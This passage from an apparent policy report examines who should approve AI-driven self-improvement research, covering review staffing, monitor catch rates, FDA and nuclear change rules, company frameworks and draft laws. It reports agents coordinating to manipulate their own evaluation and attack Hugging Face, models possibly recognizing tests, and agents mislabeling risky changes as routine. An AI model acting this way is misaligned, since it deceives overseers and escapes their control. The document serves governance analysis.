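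| Who produced this evidence? | A list of which tests and summaries AI wrote, and which people checked them | The agents that proposed the change also chose every test |
| Can the company undo it? | A saved copy of the model and a successful practice restoration | Other projects would already depend on the new model |

The number of versions matters because chance alone can produce an apparent success. Suppose the agents tried 40 versions of the penalty, none of which helped, and each had a 5 percent chance of looking better by luck. If the results were independent, the probability that at least one looked better would be 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87 percent. An approver who saw only the winning version could not know that it was one of 40. The rerun on new problems would probably show that it did not help.

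To answer the question about side effects, the separate team could plant 100 examples of misconduct and see how many the monitors catch. Suppose they catch 90 without the penalty and 70 with it. The approver then has to decide whether the savings are worth the drop in detection, and no further test can settle that. An approver who had set a minimum of 85 before seeing any results would have to refuse, but one who set it afterwards, with the large training run already scheduled, might easily persuade themselves that 70 was enough.

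## Approving each change or approving a whole programme

A separate team might need several days to answer the questions about the reasoning penalty properly, and a developer's agents could propose thousands of other changes in that time. How much work one approval covers determines whether the developer has time for such careful review.

### Five possible units

An approver could agree to a single change, an experiment, a training run, a successor model or a year's research programme. The choice would work out as follows for the reasoning penalty.

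| Unit | What the approver agrees to | What the approver can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single change | Adding the penalty to the training code | How the penalty combines with other changes |
| Experiment | Training small models with and without the penalty | What the agents do with the result |
| Training run | Training the next model with the penalty and everything else adopted by then | One item in a long list |
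| Successor model | Putting the finished model to work | How the model came to write less reasoning |
| Yearly program | A year of research into cheaper post-training | Everything the agents think of after the signature |

Requiring approval for every experiment seems excessive, since most ideas fail and never reach a large model. Approving each large pretraining run is more natural. These runs cost so much that an executive has to agree to them anyway, and the approver can refuse before the new model exists. Post-training is harder to divide into separate decisions, because developers keep adjusting a model in many shorter runs.

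Developers decide what counts as one change, so the single change is a less exact unit than it looks. Programmers usually submit code as merge requests, which can each contain many edits. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, gives internal figures from Google DeepMind. By September, AI was making 91.3 percent of code changes there, but only 11.9 percent of merge requests were "fully autonomous", meaning that people had given fewer than three rounds of instructions. The article concludes that people still had to direct, correct or partly rewrite the rest.

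A law could require approval only for fully autonomous requests, which would cut reviewing at DeepMind by 88 percent. But an employee could type a third instruction so that a request no longer counted as fully autonomous, or an agent could combine a week's edits into one request that needed only one approval.

### The cost of reviewing every step

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 agents and each makes 20 changes a day, or 20,000 in all. If a person spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 5,000 hours a day, which is full-time work for 625 people. If only 1 percent of the changes need sign-off, reviewers can spend four hours on each of those 200 changes, and 100 people are enough. In general:

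reviewers = agents × changes per agent × share needing sign-off × hours per review ÷ 8

A frontier developer could probably afford 625 salaries, but it might not find 625 people able to do the work. GovAI estimates that only thousands of researchers work on frontier AI today. Fifteen minutes is also very little time to review a change to a frontier model. It is only a little longer than people needed to deal with a hidden defect in a short programming exercise.

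A thousand agents may be far too few for the illustration. In November, the AI Security Institute (2026) sent a letter about automated AI research to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, around 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Many of them presumably do work that changes no model, but if all of them made changes at the rate supposed above, the numbers would be:

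| Agents | Policy | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Everything, 15 minutes each | 20,000 | 625 |
| 1,000 | 1 percent, four hours each | 200 | 100 |
| 30,000 | Everything, 15 minutes each | 600,000 | 18,750 |
| 30,000 | 1 percent, four hours each | 6,000 | 3,000 |

To need only 100 reviewers again, the company with 30,000 agents would have to send them just one change in 3,000. The share of changes reviewed would have to keep falling as the number of agents grew, and GovAI thinks automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

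A company that reviewed every change would probably do so perfunctorily. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026), which describes a system that searches for better AI agent designs, warns that sign-off is more likely to become a formality when more of the proposed changes are accepted. The system kept its existing design in 42 percent of decisions, which the paper counts as some protection. But the paper only recommends human sign-off and did not test it.

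*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends keeping a proposed update separate from the working system until someone has assessed it. Agents could continue working on a copy in the meantime, but if they build 50 further changes on the one under review, refusing it would mean discarding all 50, so the reviewer would be under pressure to approve it.

Reviewing 1 percent avoids most of this, but its safety depends on picking the right 1 percent. Suppose that 200 of the 20,000 daily changes are consequential and that the sorting finds 95 percent of them. Ten consequential changes a day then take effect without human review. If the sorting also flags 2 percent of the harmless changes by mistake, that adds 396 reviews to the 190 correct ones, and the company needs 293 reviewers instead of 100. The company will be tempted to flag fewer changes, which would save money immediately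 but let more consequential changes through.

### What one signature can cover

Programme authorization avoids the staffing problem. A manager reads a plan for a year of research into cheaper post-training, asks for some safeguards and signs. Months later, an agent comes up with the reasoning penalty. This is plainly research into cheaper post-training, so the authorization covers it, even though the manager hadn't considered what the penalty might do to the company's monitors.

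A manager could write a narrower authorization that covers, for example, changes to the practice problems but not to the rewards. This would have stopped the penalty. But every change outside the authorization would then need a new approval, and if agents often propose such changes, the company is back to step approval.

Agents can also go outside the authorized work without anyone noticing for a while. ai-monitor reports that in the July hacking incident, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in. No reasonable reading of an authorization would cover this, but a limit on the authorized work does little good unless someone checks that the agents stay within it.

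### Two proposals for sorting the work

One compromise is to approve routine work in bulk and important changes one at a time. Ginns and colleagues developed this approach in a paper that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in December 2026. They think a moratorium would be the obvious response to self-improving AI but see no prospect of the international agreement it would need, so they designed a way to keep people in charge while the research continues.

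| Work | Who agrees to it |
|---|---|
| Routine operations | Human researchers, in advance, when they sort a project's expected actions by risk |
| Steps that are harder to reverse, such as changes to the next model's training or evaluations | People who have received a written case |
| Creating a successor model or promoting it | A person, every time |
| Restarting a run that a monitor has frozen | A person from an external review panel, never the company alone |

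AI monitors would check the work as it happened and could freeze a run.

The scheme deals well with unforeseen kinds of action, because agents could act only through a software gateway that blocks any operation not already approved. The gateway helps less with unforeseen effects of an approved operation. If the researchers had listed "adjust how practice answers are graded" as routine, the gateway might let the reasoning penalty through. The penalty should count as a change to training and need a written case, but that depends on someone classifying it correctly.

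Ginns and colleagues tested the scheme on paper against five hypothetical incidents, each based on something AI systems had done in real experiments. They judged that it would stop three of the five before the incidents took effect. This is a modest result for a scheme with so many safeguards, although stopping an incident late is still better than missing it. The evidence is also weak, because they were assessing their own design and no company has tried it.

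A person would have to approve each successor model. This requirement is probably the most practical part of the proposal, since new generations are rare enough to allow a long review. It works less well if a company improves one model continuously, because the company then has to decide when the model has become a successor.

A Chinese proposal from July 2026 sorts AI systems by how much of the research they do. It comes from Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an essay by a commentary account of the Economic Observer, a Chinese newspaper. The essay criticizes OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for regulating according to a model's capability and the risk of catastrophe without breaking up the self-improvement loop itself. It proposes five levels:

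| Level | What the AI does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatic optimization toward a fixed goal | Isolated operation, with logs |
| 3 | Forming its own hypotheses and altering structures | Limited resources and permissions; compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Most of the research process | A special license and continuous audits |
| 5 | Complete recursive self-improvement (RSI) | No unsupervised development, in principle; the strictest safeguards and joint international assessment for every experiment |

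Four "gates" go with the levels. The capability gate limits an AI's permission to modify itself and do original research, and the resource gate controls its access to key resources. The evaluation gate divides the work so that no one system can complete the whole loop. The deployment gate requires people to approve every major change.

The essay combines programme authorization, through the level 4 license, with step approval for major changes, through the deployment gate. Ginns and colleagues also combine the two, but they would let routine work proceed at full speed even in a highly automated laboratory, whereas the essay applies its strictest rules to a whole research operation at once.

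The boundary between the Chinese levels is also difficult to apply. Anthropic would be below level 4 if only the work that Claude led in August counted, but it might already need a license if all the work in which Claude was at least a collaborator counted. A developer near the boundary would have good reason to describe its AI as a collaborator rather than the leader.

Neither proposal defines a "major" or "routine" change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* gives three useful criteria: how much of the system an update affects, how long it lasts, and how far it can spread to other parts or later systems. A note that one AI travel agent saves about one website scores low on all three, while a change to the test that every future model must pass scores high, even if it is a single line of code.

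### Listing the permitted changes in advance

US regulators already let makers of AI medical devices get some future changes approved in advance. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is impractical for AI software that its makers may want to retrain often. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review.

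The FDA's December 2024 guidance recommends that the maker describe the planned modifications, set out how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. It also recommends a limited number of specific modifications, all of which the maker can verify and validate.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and it expects hospitals to buy new scanners. Its plan could allow retraining on images from those scanners if the new version catches at least 95 percent of the strokes in a specified test set and raises no more false alarms than before. The company could release an update under the plan only if it passed this test. Teaching the software to look for tumors would fall outside the plan and need a new review.

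This arrangement works only if the maker can foresee the changes, at least by type, and can test each against a fixed standard. The device must also keep its intended use. Some AI research meets these conditions. A developer could list "make the training code faster without changing its output" and specify the test in advance, much as Anthropic does when it asks its models to speed up code. Adding more training data of a familiar kind might also qualify.

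Most of the research that worries supporters of a ban would not qualify. Developers use agents partly to find improvements that nobody has thought of, so they can't list those improvements beforehand. A frontier model also has no single intended use like detecting strokes, so passing one test reveals little about its other behavior.

A developer could still borrow the practice of setting the pass mark beforehand and apply it to every change without listing the changes. For example, an authorization could allow any change to post-training that keeps the monitors' catch rate at 85 percent or more. The reasoning penalty would fail this test even if nobody had foreseen it. The approver would only have to foresee that a change could damage monitoring, though a harm that no test measures would still get through.

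### Letting the operator judge each change

The US nuclear rule known as 10 CFR 50.59 doesn't require anyone to foresee the changes. Before a plant operates, its owner prepares a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the accidents that might happen and the reasons to think it would withstand them. The owner may later alter the plant or its procedures, or run tests that the report doesn't describe, without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But it needs approval if the change affects the technical specifications in its license or meets any of eight criteria. In summary, these cover a change that would:

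- make a known accident, or a malfunction of equipment important to safety, more than minimally more likely or more harmful;
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- depart from the methods that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The owner applies these criteria itself. It must record its reasons and send the NRC a summary of the changes at least every two years. Until 1999, the rule required approval if a change might increase the probability of an accident at all. A revision that year added the word "minimal", which gave owners some leeway, since almost any change might have some effect.

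The rule depends on a detailed account of what could go wrong. The report already analyzes known accidents, so an engineer can assess whether a new pump makes one of them more likely. AI developers have nothing as thorough. A safety case for the current model could serve as the reference document, but nobody can yet list all the ways a frontier model might fail or put reliable probabilities on them. A developer would often have to guess whether an increase in risk was "more than minimal".

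Some of the criteria would transfer better. Monitors are equipment important to safety, so a change that made them more likely to miss misconduct would need approval. The criterion on methods would cover changes to the tests a safety case relies on. Ginns and colleagues also require a written case for changes to evaluations, and such changes are easier to recognize than a small increase in risk.

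The rule's history also shows the danger of letting operators decide which of their own changes need approval. Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, after concluding that the rule did not require prior approval of the new design. In January 2012 a tube leaked, and inspections found unexpected wear in many others. The company closed the plant permanently in 2013. The NRC's inspector general reported in 2014 that agency inspectors had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in Edison's evaluation of the change.

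Prior approval might not have prevented the wear. The manufacturer's computer model had underestimated how fast steam and water would flow past the tubes, and NRC reviewers could have missed the error too. Still, Edison had a good commercial reason to avoid a long review, and a frontier developer racing its competitors would have a stronger one.

### Who does the sorting

In the scheme by Ginns and colleagues, human researchers sort the expected actions. Under the FDA's plans, the manufacturer proposes the categories and the regulator accepts or rejects them. The NRC writes the criteria, and plant owners apply them. The NRC's arrangement seems the most realistic for AI, because an outside body could write criteria but could hardly classify 20,000 changes a day.

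The developer's staff could hardly sort the changes themselves either. At one minute each, 20,000 changes a day would take about 333 hours to sort, which is full-time work for about 42 people on eight-hour days. Software will therefore have to do most of the sorting. The agents that propose the changes shouldn't choose the categories, since an agent could describe a risky change as routine.

Another AI model could sort the changes, but current models may not be reliable enough. According to ai-monitor, the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of known violations when it checked another model's behavior, and 51 percent when it could also read that model's written reasoning. Detecting violations is a different task from sorting changes, so these figures are only a rough guide. At the same error rates, a sorting model would miss 38 of the 200 consequential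 changes each day, or 102 at the higher rate.

Fixed rules would be harder to evade. A company could send every change that touches the evaluation code, the monitors or the sorting rules themselves to a person, whatever the agent said about it. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* describes something similar, with authorization checks that no proposal can edit and that reject any candidate that fails them, however well it performs. The paper admits that nothing in its system would detect a badly written rule. It recommends that different people set the limits and build the system that proposes changes, and that an independent reviewer decide which changes to adopt.

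Random checks can reveal bad sorting, though slowly. Suppose that each day the sorting treats roughly 19,400 changes as routine, ten of which are actually consequential, and that people examine 100 of the 19,400 at random. Even if they recognize every mistake they see, they have only about a 5 percent chance of finding one on a given day. Over 30 days the chance rises to nearly 80 percent, but by then about 300 consequential changes have taken effect. The company should therefore also sample more heavily where a mistake would matter most.

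### When small changes add up

Even perfect sorting of individual changes can miss their combined effect. A change that makes a research system 0.1 percent more efficient would not look worth an executive's time, but 1,000 such changes would make the system about 2.7 times as efficient if the gains multiply (1.001^1000).

Safety can deteriorate in the same way. Suppose a company treats a change as routine if it lowers the monitors' catch rate by no more than 0.2 percentage points. If the rate starts at 90 percent, 26 such changes could bring it below the 85 percent minimum. A test with 100 planted examples of misconduct couldn't reliably detect a drop of 0.2 points, so each change would probably appear to have no effect. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, describes a related failure in which the checking system drifts toward accepting updates that pass its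 local checks but increase physical danger.

A partial remedy is to compare each new version with the last one a person approved, not just with the previous version. Section 515C does something like this for medical devices. A company claiming that a new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, without the changes made later under a plan. The nuclear rule is weaker in this respect because owners compare each change with the safety report *as updated*, so the baseline can change over time.

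Changes can also interact, and twenty thousand of them form about 200 million pairs, too many to test. A developer can instead test the whole system after each batch. This is a good reason to require approval for training runs as well as for important single changes, because the approver of a run would see the total effect of thousands of steps that were each too small to review.

### When an authorization should lapse

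An expiry date is the simplest limit on an authorization, but a year may be far too long. According to ai-monitor, OpenAI's researchers each directed about half a day of agent work per workday at the start of 2026, and almost six days by the time of the AI Security Institute's letter. A manager who signed a one-year authorization in January would have approved a much smaller program than the one running in November. An authorization could therefore also cap agent hours or computing power, and lapse when the program reached the cap.

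Approval of a whole programme should lapse when the reasons for it no longer hold. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that when a system's changes alter the assumptions behind a safety proof or an oversight test, someone has to revisit it. If a manager approved a programme because the monitors could read the agents' reasoning, the approval should end once the agents stop writing it down. For this to work, the manager has to record the reasons when signing.

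Replacing the model that does the research is perhaps the clearest case for a new review. The manager judged what the old model could do and how far to trust it, and that judgment may not apply to a more capable successor that inherits the same permissions. A developer could approve the successor and renew the programme in one review, as long as the approver considers both questions.

Letting an authorization lapse in the middle of a long training run could waste months of work, so managers would be inclined to renew it without much thought. The developer could reduce that pressure by scheduling renewals for points where it can save the model and stop without losing much work. If nobody renews the authorization, the agents should stop at the next such point, so that continuing always requires someone to decide.

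## Who may give the approval

The person who decides whether the research continues could work for the developer, for a national regulator or for an international body. Their employer largely determines what they know, how quickly they can act and what they would lose by refusing.

### Developers as their own approvers

A developer's staff know its systems better than anyone else. They can read the agents' records, repeat a suspicious test the same day and stop a run before it finishes. When OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August, it acted on early test results that an outside regulator would probably have received later.

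Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also thinks a careful developer can improve its rivals' conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, strict approvals at one company could spread without a law. But Amodei is judging his own company's influence, and he evidently doesn't expect a good example to be enough, since the same essay asks for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

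The main objection to letting a company give the approval is that it would be judging its own work while competing with others. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In September both were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety concerns would delay his company's sale. AI stocks fell that week after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown.

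Even a company without rivals would weigh the risk differently from the public. Suppose an improvement step would earn a developer $20 billion but has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that does $5 trillion in damage to the world. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the step isn't worth taking. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion, and approving the step looks profitable.

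### What the companies' rules say

Several developers have written rules about automated AI research, including Anthropic in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), and Google DeepMind in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| Company | Threshold | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at twice the earlier rate, with AI a plausible cause | Anthropic | Risk reports, with provisions for outside review |
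| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for months | The same | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
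| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI at about the same cost | An internal governance body | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

Google DeepMind's rule comes closest of these to a substantive approval clause, because someone has to accept a safety case before the company uses a model widely in its own research. However, the person who accepts it works for Google. OpenAI's rule would require the most drastic response, but only once AI could already do all the research.

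Anthropic has already had to apply its threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors in a November 10 filing that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner points out that both can be true, since one judgment concerns a single model and the other the direction of the research. Declaring the threshold met before a model clearly crossed it was the cautious choice, but the company made that choice alone and needed nobody's permission to continue.

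Outsiders had some influence. METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic's August risk report, and partly did. It could also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, but it could not delay a model.

The companies can also change these rules. Anthropic calls its policy "a voluntary framework", and it put five versions into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It publishes marked-up comparisons of most versions, and frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast. But the May revision altered one of the policy's danger thresholds, which means the company both sets the thresholds and decides when it has met them. The February version made more fundamental changes. It dropped an earlier promise to pause training whenever safeguards fell short, and made some commitments depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework likewise lets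 the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI could then approve something it would otherwise have refused.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It says models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around a rule. These rules would help a refusal of approval take effect, whoever made it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and wants a revised version to guide development from 2027.

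The US government has so far mostly encouraged companies to supervise themselves. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what they call super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves".

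Companies also try to influence who else gets a say. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the bill would arguably have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. Six weeks later Amodei published his more demanding principles, so the company's position may have changed.

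### National regulators

A government can compel a company to hand over records and can punish it for lying, and government officials don't lose money when a model is late. Governments also have knowledge that developers lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence, secure computing facilities, and expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

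Regulators usually act when a company releases a product, which may be too late in the case of self-improvement. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first. A model could spend months helping to build its successor before anyone applied to release it. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations therefore asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding standards.

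By early December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. According to the paper, none clearly requires a company to get permission before using a model in its own research, though the SAFE AI Act comes close.

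Under that draft, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before they were deployed, whether internally or externally, and models would have to meet government standards. Requiring a test is weaker than requiring permission. The Commerce Secretary could block a release, but whether a bad result would also stop the company from using the model in its own research would depend on how officials wrote and enforced the standards.

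The draft also gives powers over research to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's body for evaluating AI. CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. They would also let a regulator define meaningful approval without having to approve every step, which is probably the most useful thing a government could add to an approval clause.

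The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline in November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models, and said states could adopt stronger protections. The emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If developers are progressing at twice the earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic, they would make as much progress in those 18 months as they previously made in three years.

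Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license only to release a model. A developer could use an unreleased model for research without one.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft relied on public disclosure in place of government approval. Large developers would have had to publish a framework that covered, among other things, their decisions about internal use, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the part on frontier AI as a separate bill on July 23, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, called fast for Congress on anything. Trahan's revised version still has no binding federal safety standards. (Bills from Khanna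 and from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would start from a ban.)

The EU's AI Act doesn't require permission for internal research either. It generally exempts research and development on a model before the model reaches the market, and its preamble says the duties on general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Developers that sign the accompanying voluntary code of practice agree to assess severe risks throughout a model's life and to send the EU's AI Office a report before release, but the report is not a request for approval. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model once it is on the market.

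In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how the US and EU rules of 2025 treat internal systems. They found that unclear scope could let such systems escape the rules, that assessments made at one point in time miss later changes, and that regulators know much less than the companies. For example, an assessment made in January would be a poor guide in June to a research system that its own agents had altered every day.

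China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for many public services, but exempt companies that don't offer the technology to the public. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from a Chinese standards committee, comes closer to covering internal use. It proposes registering systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning power and requiring safety protection throughout their life cycle, including during research. It also lists the risk that AI will copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to seize control. But registration is not the same as approval, and the framework contains principles and guidelines without penalties. In November 2026 China's planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng. Those standards might eventually cover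 internal research.

| Law or proposal | Permission for internal use in research? | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | No clear permit, but government tests, standards and possible limits on growth | Tests and standards; the Commerce Secretary can block |
| MONITOR Act | No | Approval |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No | No routine approval; the government can block dangerous models |
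| EU AI Act and code of practice | No | Risk assessment and a report |
| China's 2023 rules | No | Assessment and registration for many public services |

A regulator with the right powers might still lack the staff to use them. In comments on the proposed framework *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that if CAISI missed its evaluation deadline, developers could release a model before CAISI had finished evaluating it, and that CAISI couldn't block a release in any case.

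A national regulator could realistically approve successor models and perhaps yearly programs, but it would have to leave individual steps to the company and check a sample of them. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year. In the earlier illustration, a developer with 1,000 agents needed 100 people to review 1 percent of its changes properly, so five such developers would need 500. Spending the whole $84 million on those reviewers would pay them $168,000 each, far less than leading developers pay experienced researchers, and would leave nothing for computers.

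Regulators are also less independent of their national industry than of any one company. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI equipment and buildings could reach 2.5 percent of US GDP next year, so a refusal that hurt the leading developers would probably hurt the whole economy. TC260's framework lists "Prioritize the innovative development of AI" among its safety principles. A government that sees AI as a race with a foreign rival may worry more about delaying its own leading developer than about giving it approval.

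### An international body

No international body exists to give this approval, but one could consider the harm that an accident in one country would do in others. It could also ease the prisoner's dilemma between states, since each government could accept limits knowing that its rivals faced them too.

The September 2026 leaders' call contains the most prominent proposal for one. The text published by Finland's president lists 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, including Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada, Anthony Albanese of Australia, Lawrence Wong of Singapore, William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa. The call remained open to others, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries. The United States and China, where the leading developers are, had not signed.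 Neither had Britain, France, Japan or India, though Britain's prime minister wants to broker a global agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

The leaders ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. This body could tell governments what a good approval requires and help them check whether one met the standard, but it would not give approvals itself. A body without power over companies is easier for governments to accept, and its standards could later become conditions for a national license.

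The Future of Life Institute welcomed the call and asked for more. Its policy director, Brakel, called the proposed institution and on-site inspectors "excellent first steps" but warned governments not to shield companies from liability in return. He also wanted investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between China and the United States. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), demanded that governments require licenses before both development and release, and bar from national markets any company that can't meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm. Such liability might deter an executive even where the possible damage far exceeds what the company could pay.

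Aguirre would not license RSI at all. He lists it separately, as something governments should halt. On that view, it is a mistake to look for the right approver, at least until somebody can show that the process is safe. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* takes a similar position on superintelligence and is meant to stop anyone from building it.

Any of this would need the two countries that stayed away to take part. Trump rejected international governance of AI at the UN the same week, as Aguirre's statement notes. Amodei favors coordination with China on safety, but he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. An American official who shared that belief would be reluctant to let a body with Chinese members delay an American model.

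### Sharing the decision

A law could divide the decision so that no single approver's weakness is fatal. With two keys, the developer and a regulator would both have to agree. The benefit depends on how well each of them checks. Suppose each approver catches 39 percent of harmful steps, the share of hidden defects that people fixed in the coding experiment described earlier, and wrongly refuses 5 percent of harmless ones. If their errors are independent:

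| Rule | Harmful steps that go ahead | Harmless steps refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver decides | 61 percent | 5 percent |
| Both must agree | 37 percent | About 10 percent |
| Either may approve | 85 percent | 0.25 percent |

The last row shows what happens when a company can take a refused proposal to a different approver or move the work to a country with a more lenient regulator. A second approver who can't block the first makes things worse. Requiring both approvals also helps less if the approvers' errors aren't independent, for instance because both read the same AI-written report.

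Another option is to let the government block work but not approve it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes letting the government go to court to block or halt a system's development, internal deployment or outside use when other safeguards fail. This needs far fewer officials than routine approval, because the government has to act only when it objects. It also avoids giving a dangerous model official approval. But work continues while officials are unaware of a problem or still preparing their case. ARI would partly address this by requiring developers to report confidentially on how far they have automated their own research.

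Public consultation would give a say to people who bear the risk without sharing the profits. It seems better suited to setting rules than to making individual decisions. The public could reasonably comment on how much danger is acceptable or which steps need a regulator's consent, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors have invited roughly this kind of feedback from experts. A consultation on one successor model would be slower and less informed. A company would also presumably show the public much less than Anthropic showed METR.

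### When the approvers disagree

Suppose a US developer has trained a model and expects it to do most of the work of building its successor. The company's safety committee approves the model for internal use. The US government receives the file and doesn't reply. Canada objects that the safety case relies on tests the model may have recognized as tests.

| Arrangement | Effect of the US government's silence | Effect of Canada's objection |
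|---|---|---|
| Company approval | None; the work goes ahead | A protest, or limits on the company's business in Canada |
| SAFE AI Act draft, once in force | Officials have neglected their duty to test the model | None in law, but it could influence the testers |
| Government veto through the courts | The work goes ahead | None, unless it persuades Washington to sue |
| Two keys, held by company and government | The work waits | It may persuade Washington to keep waiting |
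| The institution in the leaders' call | None | A meeting, if the model has crossed a threshold |

The outcome depends mostly on how the law treats a regulator's failure to answer. If silence counts as consent, an understaffed regulator approves applications it has had no time to read. If silence counts as refusal, officials can stop a company without giving a reason, and the company has no decision to appeal. A drafter could require the regulator to issue a decision with reasons by a deadline, and keep the model out of research until that decision arrives. If the regulator missed the deadline, a court could order it to decide, and would not have to rule on the model's safety itself.

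Canada's objection is harder to accommodate. Canadians could suffer from an accident in California, so it seems wrong to ignore them. But if any state could veto a step, few steps would go ahead. If each of the 192 other UN members had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting for a bad reason, the chance of at least one such objection would be 1 − 0.99^192, or about 85 percent. Some states would also object simply to slow a competitor.

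An objection could instead trigger a limited delay. Canada would have to state a specific flaw, in this case that the model might have behaved well because it recognized the tests. Evaluators employed by neither government would have 30 days to look for that flaw. The company could then proceed unless they found it or a large majority of states voted to extend the delay. The developer would have to let in foreign evaluators, and the United States would have to agree to the delay in advance. It would agree most readily before it knew which country's developer would be the first to need approval.

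## Bans with exceptions by permission in technology law

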